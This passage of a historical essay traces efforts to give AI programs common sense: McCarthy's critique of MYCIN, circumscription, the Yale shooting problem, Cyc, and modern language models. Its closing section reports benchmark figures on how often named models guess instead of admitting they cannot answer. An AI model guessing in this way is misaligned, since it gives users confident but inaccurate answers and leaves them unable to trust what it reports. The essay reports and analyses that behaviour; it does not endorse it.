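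The third kind concerns objects in space, which people understand from partial information. McCarthy could see only the front of a man in his audience, but he didn't expect the man's back to stick out two feet. The fourth is knowledge about who knows what. For example, Dr. Smith will know about cholera because he specializes in tropical medicine. The fifth covers other people's beliefs and wishes, such as a patient's refusal to take foul-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it.

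The last kind is everyday physics. If McCarthy had knocked the glass of water off his podium, everyone in the room would have known that the glass would break and that the water wouldn't splash ten feet. They would not have solved the equations of fluid flow, for which they had neither the data nor the time.

Only the first two kinds are directly relevant to MYCIN as it existed. McCarthy thought spatial knowledge was probably unimportant for it, and he introduced the remaining kinds with "an advanced MYCIN" or a robot physician in mind. His list is therefore mostly an argument about programs people might want later.

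McCarthy's own tools could not handle the cholera case either. He called finding a convenient way to express concurrent events "a major unsolved problem of AI". The logic he then used described an event by the situation that followed it, so it could not represent a drug and a disease acting at the same time, with the outcome depending on which acted faster.

### One fact, several uses

McCarthy doubted that production rules could represent common-sense facts. His example was the fact that two colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use it to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to explain a silence. Someone who hears brakes squeal but no crash can conclude that the cars didn't collide. He argued that a production rule contains the fact "only as part of a specific procedure", so each new use needs another rule.

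The builders of MYCIN credited McCarthy with the distinction and agreed that rules state facts in the context of their use, whereas logical sentences are meant to state them independently of any use. They also cited the Advice Taker and shared its aim, and they had designed MYCIN's rules so that a doctor could add one without reprogramming the rest.

The builders' own experience with GUIDON, a tutoring program based on MYCIN's rules, is better evidence for McCarthy's objection than the colliding objects are. They had assumed that rules good enough for expert diagnosis would also be good enough for teaching, but this "turned out to be false". If A causes B through two intermediate steps, a MYCIN rule might go straight from A to B. That is enough to treat a patient, but a student needs the intermediate steps to understand and remember the rule. The builders thought they could add the causal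 steps as further rules, but that the rest of the program still couldn't use them as freely as one might like.

In another example, McCarthy told MYCIN that a culture came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and that the patient was male. MYCIN accepted this. Its builders describe a rule by which MYCIN concluded that a male patient was not pregnant, which they added to spare users silly questions. A person who knows that men don't get pregnant will also doubt that the fluid was amniotic, but MYCIN used the rule only to skip those questions.

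McCarthy had a more technical objection as well. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986), he considered why canning works. A sealed container counts as sterile once no bacterium inside it is alive, and heat kills bacteria. To conclude that heating a sealed can makes it sterile, one reasons about an arbitrary bacterium in the can:

1. Heating the can heats everything inside it, including this bacterium.
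2. A heated bacterium dies, so this one is dead.
3. Nothing in the argument depended on which bacterium it was, so all of them are dead.
4. The can is sealed and every bacterium in it is dead, so the can is sterile.

A production system matches its rules against particular, named things. It could reach step 2 for one bacterium after another, but not step 3, because nobody has a list of the bacteria in a can. McCarthy admitted that this limitation makes production systems faster, and that most everyday human reasoning doesn't seem to need more.

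Ordinary deduction doesn't cover every use of the collision fact either. From "collisions make noise", one can deduce that a silent pair of cars didn't collide, but not that a noise came from a collision, because something else may have caused it. Since collisions only *often* make a noise, even the first conclusion is a sensible guess that a further fact could overturn.

### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

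Deduction in standard logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, a new fact can make you withdraw a conclusion even if it contradicts nothing you already knew. For example, if you know that McCarthy has a car, you may decide to ask him for a ride. You drop the idea when you learn that the car is being fixed, and take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

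McCarthy added a formal way of guessing to logic, which some researchers had concluded was the wrong tool. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, he described the method as a way for a program to jump to the conclusion that the objects it can show to have a property are the only ones that do. The program assumes that the property is true of as few things as the stated facts allow.

Marvin Minsky had challenged the advocates of logic to express what people know about which birds can fly. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, did it with a predicate `ab`, for "abnormal". Everything is abnormal in some way, so he applied the predicate to numbered aspects of a thing. A bird that is abnormal in its flying can still be normal in having feathers. In slightly simplified notation, the sentences needed for penguins are:

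1. `¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x)`: a thing can't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
2. `bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x))`: birds are abnormal in that way, so sentence 1 doesn't ground them.
3. `bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)`: a bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
4. `penguin(x) → bird(x)`: penguins are birds.
5. `penguin(x) → ab(aspect2(x))`: penguins are abnormal in aspect 2, which stops sentence 3 from applying.
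6. `penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect4(x)) → ¬flies(x)`: a penguin can't fly unless it is abnormal in yet another way.

Call these sentences, together with the facts about particular animals, A. Let P stand for the predicates whose extent is open, here `ab`, `flies`, `bird` and `penguin`. Circumscribing `ab` produces this formula:

`A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [A(P′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z (ab′(z) ↔ ab(z))]`

It means that A is true, and that no other choice of the predicates would keep A true with fewer abnormalities.

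Suppose the program's only fact about Tweety is `bird(Tweety)`. Sentence 2 then implies `ab(aspect1(Tweety))`. Nothing implies that Tweety is abnormal in aspect 2, so circumscription gives `¬ab(aspect2(Tweety))`, and sentence 3 then gives `flies(Tweety)`.

If we now add `penguin(Tweety)`, sentence 5 implies `ab(aspect2(Tweety))`, so sentence 3 no longer applies and the program can no longer conclude that Tweety flies. No sentence implies that Tweety is abnormal in aspect 4, so circumscription gives `¬ab(aspect4(Tweety))`, and sentence 6 then gives `¬flies(Tweety)`. The conclusion has reversed although nobody deleted or edited a sentence. If someone later finds a penguin that can fly, they can add a sentence that makes it abnormal in aspect 4.

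The method needs care. Given only the six general sentences and no facts about Tweety, the program would conclude that there are no birds, because that minimizes the number of abnormalities. Someone has to decide which predicates may vary. McCarthy proposed storing those decisions in a separate "policy" database, an idea he called "somewhat unsatisfactory". He also thought the theory's unintuitive aspects were a blemish.

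Circumscription also doesn't weigh evidence. McCarthy recommended it for cases where the facts permit "snap decisions", which diagnosis often doesn't allow. MYCIN mostly avoided having to withdraw conclusions by collecting evidence for and against many organisms, adjusting their certainty factors, and deciding only at the end which to keep. This was probably the better method for choosing among likely bacteria. Circumscription is better suited to a general statement with an open-ended list of exceptions, when nobody has numerical estimates.

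### A database for any program

McCarthy wanted such statements to help make AI more general. He had given his Turing Award lecture on generality in 1971 but never managed to write it up to his satisfaction. In 1986 he wrote *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* in its place, and it was published in 1987. In it he described two symptoms of the field's lack of generality. A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole program, and nobody knew how to make a database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

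The database would contain what a robot needs to know about moving objects, what people can be expected to know about their families, and the facts about buying and selling. McCarthy regarded finding a language for writing all this as "the key problem of generality in AI". His goal differed from that of the General Problem Solver (GPS), with which Feigenbaum and his colleagues had grouped the Advice Taker. McCarthy thought GPS had failed partly because most of the knowledge needed to solve problems doesn't fit rules for transforming one expression into another.

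McCarthy's work on actions shows how hard the language was to find. In the situation calculus, which he developed in the 1960s, `result(e, s)` is the situation that follows when event e happens in situation s. One sentence can state that painting a block red makes it red. But the program also needs sentences stating that painting the block doesn't move it and that moving it doesn't change its color. Ten actions and ten features can require nearly a hundred such sentences, and every new action adds more. He called this the frame problem. Circumscription allowed a shorter statement, that an object keeps its color through any event unless something is abnormal. The Yale shooting problem soon showed that this approach could fail.

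McCarthy admitted that little of the database existed. Whenever he chose axioms, he could think of a situation where they failed, such as a bird with its feet encased in concrete. A critic could challenge even "the book is on the table" by asking what may lie between the book and the table, or whether "on" means anything in a spacecraft. He suggested attaching each sentence to a context, so that Watson could be a doctor in the Sherlock Holmes stories and something else in another setting. He called these ideas "unpleasantly vague" but better than anything available in 1971.

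An audience member at the earlier lecture had already complained about this. He told McCarthy that saying programs need common sense was like saying he could have saved his own airfare from Washington if he could fly, and he asked how anyone was to give programs common sense. McCarthy replied that he had chosen to talk about the problems rather than the progress. He also insisted that the need for common sense was not a truism, since MYCIN and chess programs did useful work without it. In the first part of his reply, McCarthy avoided the question. He had a method for handling exceptions, but he had none for concurrent events and no database.

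In the panel discussion printed with his 1983 manuscript of the lecture, McCarthy put human-level AI between 5 and 500 years away and said that the obstacle was missing concepts, not the time needed to enter data. Feigenbaum, by contrast, considered getting knowledge out of experts the bottleneck. McCarthy explained in 1986 that he had not tried to build the Advice Taker because he first wanted to learn how to express common sense in logic. He added that he might be discouraged from continuing if people using other approaches were having "significant success in achieving generality".

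## Later attempts to give machines common sense

McCarthy had hoped to solve the frame problem with circumscription, by having a program assume that facts persist unless something is abnormal. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, two computer scientists at Yale, tried this on a very short story and got the wrong result. McDermott had helped invent another logic for the same kind of reasoning, and it failed on the story too.

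### The Yale shooting problem

In the story, a person is alive when someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots. Hanks and McDermott (1986) needed four axioms to describe it in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. In slightly simplified notation, `true(f, s)` means fact f holds in situation s, and `ab(f, e, s)` means something about event e in situation s stops f from being true.

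1. `true(alive, S0)`: the person is alive at the start.
2. `true(loaded, result(load, s))`: loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. `true(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ true(dead, result(shoot, s))`: a shot from a loaded gun kills the person, so it is abnormal with respect to staying alive.
4. `true(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → true(f, result(e, s))`: a fact stays true through an event unless something is abnormal.

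Loading leads from S0 to S1, waiting leads to S2, and shooting leads to S3. Almost anyone who hears the story concludes that the person is dead in S3.

Every version of the story contains at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it isn't, it stopped being loaded during the wait, and axiom 4 makes that abnormal. Two versions get by with only one:

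| | Intended story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading (S1) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting (S2) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting (S3) | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends the person's life | the gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

Circumscription rejects a version only if another version has just some of the same abnormalities and no new ones. Neither of these versions is rejected by that standard, so the program may conclude only what is true in both. It can conclude that the person is alive in S2, but it can't determine whether the person is dead in S3. The axioms neither state nor rule out that waiting unloads a gun, and if it does, the person need not die.

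Hanks and McDermott traced the trouble to the direction of reasoning. Someone who starts at S0 and assumes at each step that things are normal concludes that the person dies. Someone who starts at S3 can first assume that the shot was normal and the person survived it. The gun must then have been empty, so the wait must have unloaded it. People prefer to reason forward in time here, but circumscription treats both directions the same. Hanks and McDermott found the same two stories in the default logic of the computer scientist Raymond Reiter and in McDermott's own system, and also when they represented time in a different way.

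### Repairs to the logic

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the story in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Under this rule, the gun stays loaded and the person dies, because the shot comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz got the same answer by changing circumscription to minimize abnormalities one at a time, in an order the user specifies.

Hanks and McDermott thought these repairs gave up what had made circumscription attractive. It was supposed to be a simple addition to logic that worked for any problem. With the repairs, somebody had to decide which conclusions were sensible and then find a formula that produced them, so that "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". They also noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to suspect the gun was no longer loaded.

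Preferring late abnormalities also goes wrong when a program has to explain something that has already happened. *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, a 1989 paper, describes a "murder mystery" in which someone fires a gun and then waits, and Fred is dead at the end. The program isn't told whether the gun was loaded. The obvious explanation is that it was and that the shot killed him, so the abnormality comes at the shot. The other possibility is that the gun was empty and Fred died for no reason during the wait. That abnormality comes later, so a program that prefers late abnormalities will choose the unexplained death.

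McCarthy took the problem seriously but didn't accept the general conclusion. In a message to the two authors, *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (McCarthy, 1986), he wrote that he was surprised by how pessimistic they were about logic "on the small amount of evidence you have". He suggested that different axioms might work, such as ones that treated causes as objects. He argued that to show logic couldn't do the job, someone would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. He added that this had already happened once, when researchers discovered that everything they had called logic was monotonic.

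McCarthy also denied that circumscription must always choose between conflicting conclusions. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally aren't, and that Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Circumscription then leaves open whether he is a pacifist, which McCarthy thought was exactly right. It can still conclude from other rules that Nixon is conservative. This is a good defense of the Nixon case, since a sensible person would also be unsure, but it doesn't help with the gun example, where people readily reach a conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged that the main problem remained.

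In 1991 Reiter published a method that avoids the problem by not minimizing abnormality. Someone lists every kind of event that can make a fact true or false, and the program treats the list as complete. Under the resulting axiom, a gun is loaded after an event if the event loaded it, or if it was loaded before and the event didn't unload it. Waiting isn't on the list of events that unload guns, so the death follows by ordinary deduction. But anyone who thinks of a new way to unload a gun has to rewrite the axiom, whereas McCarthy had wanted to be able to add a sentence and leave the rest alone.

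### Feigenbaum's case for breadth

By this time Feigenbaum had also concluded that expert systems needed common sense. He and Douglas Lenat, who had earned his doctorate at Stanford, set out a plan for supplying it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987). They first restated Feigenbaum's view of specialist knowledge as the "knowledge principle". They estimated that for many useful tasks, 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough to match a competent practitioner. Beyond full expert level, each further rule adds little.

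They then added the "breadth hypothesis", which says that in an unexpected situation a program often has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. They used McCarthy's word, "brittleness", for the way expert systems fail without this ability. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. A program that schedules factory machines might not cope if someone drilled a hole through the base of one. Most people would see that the machine could still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through.

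The two authors expected readers to be surprised that they, "of all people", were now recommending breadth. They saw no contradiction, because they still thought that most of a program's power came from specific expertise and that general knowledge was for cases the expertise did not cover.

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for this hypothesis than for the knowledge principle. Some of the evidence came from language. Anyone who reads that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon. The rest came from AM and Eurisko, two programs by Lenat that searched for new concepts. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical ideas and a few hundred rules of thumb. Both programs produced surprising results and then stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of knowledge the programs started with and thought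 the programs' methods were probably adequate. Their explanation is plausible, but they described no experiment that tested it by giving Eurisko much more knowledge and keeping its methods the same.

In the paper, Feigenbaum came much closer to McCarthy's view of what programs lacked, but the two still disagreed about how to supply it. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that "no sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure" was necessary, and they mocked researchers who hoped to "axiomatize the world, and deduce everything". McCarthy thought the field was missing basic concepts. Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed that nobody yet knew how to represent time, space and belief well, but they treated this as an engineering problem. They would start entering knowledge and extend the language whenever something was awkward to express. They required each part of the collection to be consistent, but not the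 whole, and pointed out that physicists had worked for decades with conflicting wave and particle models of light.

The paper is less fair to McCarthy when it cites the Advice Taker as an example of the view that power lies in reasoning rather than in the knowledge base. McCarthy had wanted a large stock of general facts since 1958, and the paper proposes the same thing.

### Cyc

Lenat had already started this work in 1984 as the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium of computer companies in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave the project's purpose as overcoming "brittleness and knowledge acquisition bottlenecks", which were McCarthy's and Feigenbaum's main complaints about expert systems, respectively.

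Under the plan, people would first enter a broad base of knowledge by hand, which would take about a decade. The program could then use this knowledge to learn faster by reading, and eventually it would make discoveries. To build the base, Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking mainly for what the writer expected readers to know already. If an article explained that a process uses up coke to turn ore into metal, they recorded that coke and ore must be worth less than metal, and then the general rule that the products of a commercial process are worth more than what goes into it.

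Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that under a million frames, each a structured entry for one concept, would be enough, and that the work would take about $50 million and 200 person-years. They reached one of their three rough estimates of the total by multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another came from Marvin Minsky, who assumed that people store four new items an hour from birth to adulthood. On that budget, each person would have to think through and enter about 5,000 frames a year, or 20 every working day. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the knowledge principle overwhelming, but the evidence that anyone could complete the plan by 2000 only "suggestive".

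In 2007 Feigenbaum gave a much larger figure, telling the Computer History Museum that people know "hundreds of millions to billions of things". A frame can hold several facts, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, at the rate assumed in 1987, entering even 100 million items would take 20,000 person-years. This helps to explain why he had come to think that machines would have to learn by reading.

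The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith doubted the schedule in his 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He wrote that they proposed, in a fairly short time, "to accomplish what others spend lives on", meaning the work of deciding what kinds of things there are. The philosopher Jack Copeland quoted this remark with approval. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), he reported that the project had spent most of its first five years on its ontology, out of a decade planned for entering knowledge by hand. This counts in favor of McCarthy's view that concepts were the obstacle.

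Copeland thought the result was still poor. Cyc treated the substance gold as the set of all gold things. By that definition, if all the gold in the world vanished except for someone's gold teeth, gold would be the set of those teeth. He predicted that such mistakes would cause more trouble as Cyc grew. He criticized the design but didn't measure how often it led Cyc to a wrong answer. Most people couldn't define a substance either, and they reason about gold without difficulty.

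Copeland's other main example is more damaging, because it concerns the Yale shooting problem. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc with Lenat, proposed that the program should prefer the version of events with the fewest changes that it couldn't trace to a known type of cause. Cyc had a rule that shooting people with a loaded gun kills them. If it had no rule about what unloads a gun, it would choose the version in which the victim dies. But Copeland pointed out that once someone adds the rule that removing the bullets unloads a gun, Cyc has a possible cause for each change and can no longer choose between the versions. So the method worked only as long as the program lacked a piece of common sense. An obvious fix is to count only causes that the story mentions, since nobody in it removes any bullets. The program would then have to assume that the story leaves out nothing important, and deciding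 when that is safe also takes common sense.

McCarthy asked people to try several things for him in Cyc, and he told the Computer History Museum that it had "never really worked out". In one test, which was to arrange a dinner, Cyc's knowledge included the fact that a dinner requires a table and silverware, but not that diners can share one table while each needs their own silverware. McCarthy added that this was a long time ago and that Cyc might have improved. One informal test can't show how reliable a program is, but a large store of general knowledge was supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

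Lenat and Guha had put the chance of success at 50 to 60 percent. According to a history of the project at neonvagabond.xyz, based on archival research, Lenat's 40-year attempt to build general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic failed. That is right by the standard of 1987, since Cyc didn't reach human breadth of knowledge by reading and go on to make discoveries. The failure doesn't show which part of the plan was wrong. Cyc may have needed better concepts, far more knowledge or a different way of getting it.

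### The two men look back

McCarthy thought that Cyc had been worthwhile and that Lenat had "made a real good try". He told the Computer History Museum that there should be more such projects with a different approach, though he wasn't sure which one. He accepted that hopes of quick success with logic had been disappointed, and said the same of neural networks. But he still called logic "inevitable" for AI, as calculus is for physical systems. He advised students to formalize particular areas of common sense, and guessed that formalizing about 20 such areas might be enough to make progress toward a general theory.

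One such area was secrecy. In a problem from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, two people are planning a birthday present for a third, who must not find out what it is. They have to know not to discuss it in front of her or leave it lying around. McCarthy said that the learning programs he had read about only learned to tell categories apart, and that no learning program would learn about secrecy from experience.

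Feigenbaum also had doubts about machine learning. After his former student Tom Mitchell gave a talk on statistical learning, Feigenbaum asked him, "Tom, is that all there is?" He told the Computer History Museum that Einstein hadn't worked by finding statistical patterns in nature. When asked whether he was happy with the progress of research on induction, his original goal, he answered "absolutely not".

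Feigenbaum blamed the failure of the companies that sold expert systems on their management and their customers, not on the ideas behind the systems. He said that Teknowledge, which he had helped to found, was badly managed, and that IntelliCorp, another of his companies, put its money into software products instead of helping customers with large problems. Customers' computer departments then insisted on rewriting the systems in conventional languages. Feigenbaum had a stake in this explanation, but other participants gave a similar account of what happened to the technology. In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), Reid Smith, who had spent 30 years on the program committee of a conference on applied AI, said that authors had stopped writing about expert systems because "everybody does it". He compared this to not mentioning that a program is written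 in Fortran.

Lenat was also at the meeting. According to a historian there, Lenat had said that morning that his company, Cycorp, had dropped its general problem solver because it was too slow, and that Cyc now chose among specialized methods. This resembles the switch that Feigenbaum's group had built into DENDRAL. Feigenbaum said that the absence of general intelligence was an "empirical observation". In his view, a program is almost entirely knowledge, with a small reasoning engine at the bottom that needs some basic logic and "maybe a little bit of extra stuff from John McCarthy's work".

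### Knowledge learned from text

By 2018 Feigenbaum had seen machine learning succeed where his own methods had not. He told the Computer History Museum meeting that the computational linguists in AI hadn't been able to solve translation. Google solved it by collecting enormous numbers of texts that people had already translated, such as Canadian documents in both English and French. He compared knowledge from experts and knowledge learned from data to two forms of gold. From a doctor, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust", meaning expertise and good judgment together. A learning program gets gold dust and needs perhaps 100,000 grains. His example was a program that learned to classify skin diseases from labeled photographs.

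This doesn't remove brittleness by itself. A classifier whose only possible answers are skin diseases will diagnose one in a photograph of a rusty car, like the imaginary expert system of 1987, unless its builders add a way to reject the picture.

Feigenbaum expected the best systems to combine learning with rules. He cited Mobileye, a maker of cameras for self-driving cars, whose chief executive had spoken of employing 600 people to write rules. He also thought that some tasks, such as constructing a scientific theory or writing a novel, would remain purely symbolic. But language models, which learn from data, now write fiction and prove new theorems.

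A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing, and in doing so it picks up a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody entered. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected machine reading to become useful only after people had built a large knowledge base by hand. They included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes that they thought would not come true.

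Current language models easily handle the examples of Napoleon and Wellington, the silverware, and keeping a birthday present secret. These examples have been in print for years, so their training data may include them, but models also handle new ones that users make up. McCarthy was therefore wrong about secrecy, at least if reading counts as experience. A user who doesn't know how a language model works can also tell it a new fact in plain English and have it use that fact in the same conversation. That is much of what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. However, the model doesn't store its knowledge as separate sentences that someone could inspect, correct and move to another program.

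Broad knowledge hasn't reliably taught models to recognize when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall but had a rate of 59 percent. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

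The rate doesn't show how often a model is wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 30 correctly and guesses on only 11 percent of the rest gives about eight.

Brittleness in McCarthy's sense is a broader fault. It includes being hard to extend, which this test doesn't measure, and failing to detect that a case is outside the program's scope, which can happen even when the program has every fact it was asked for. A model could score zero by declining every factual question it couldn't answer and still recommend tetracycline to a cholera patient without mentioning fluids.
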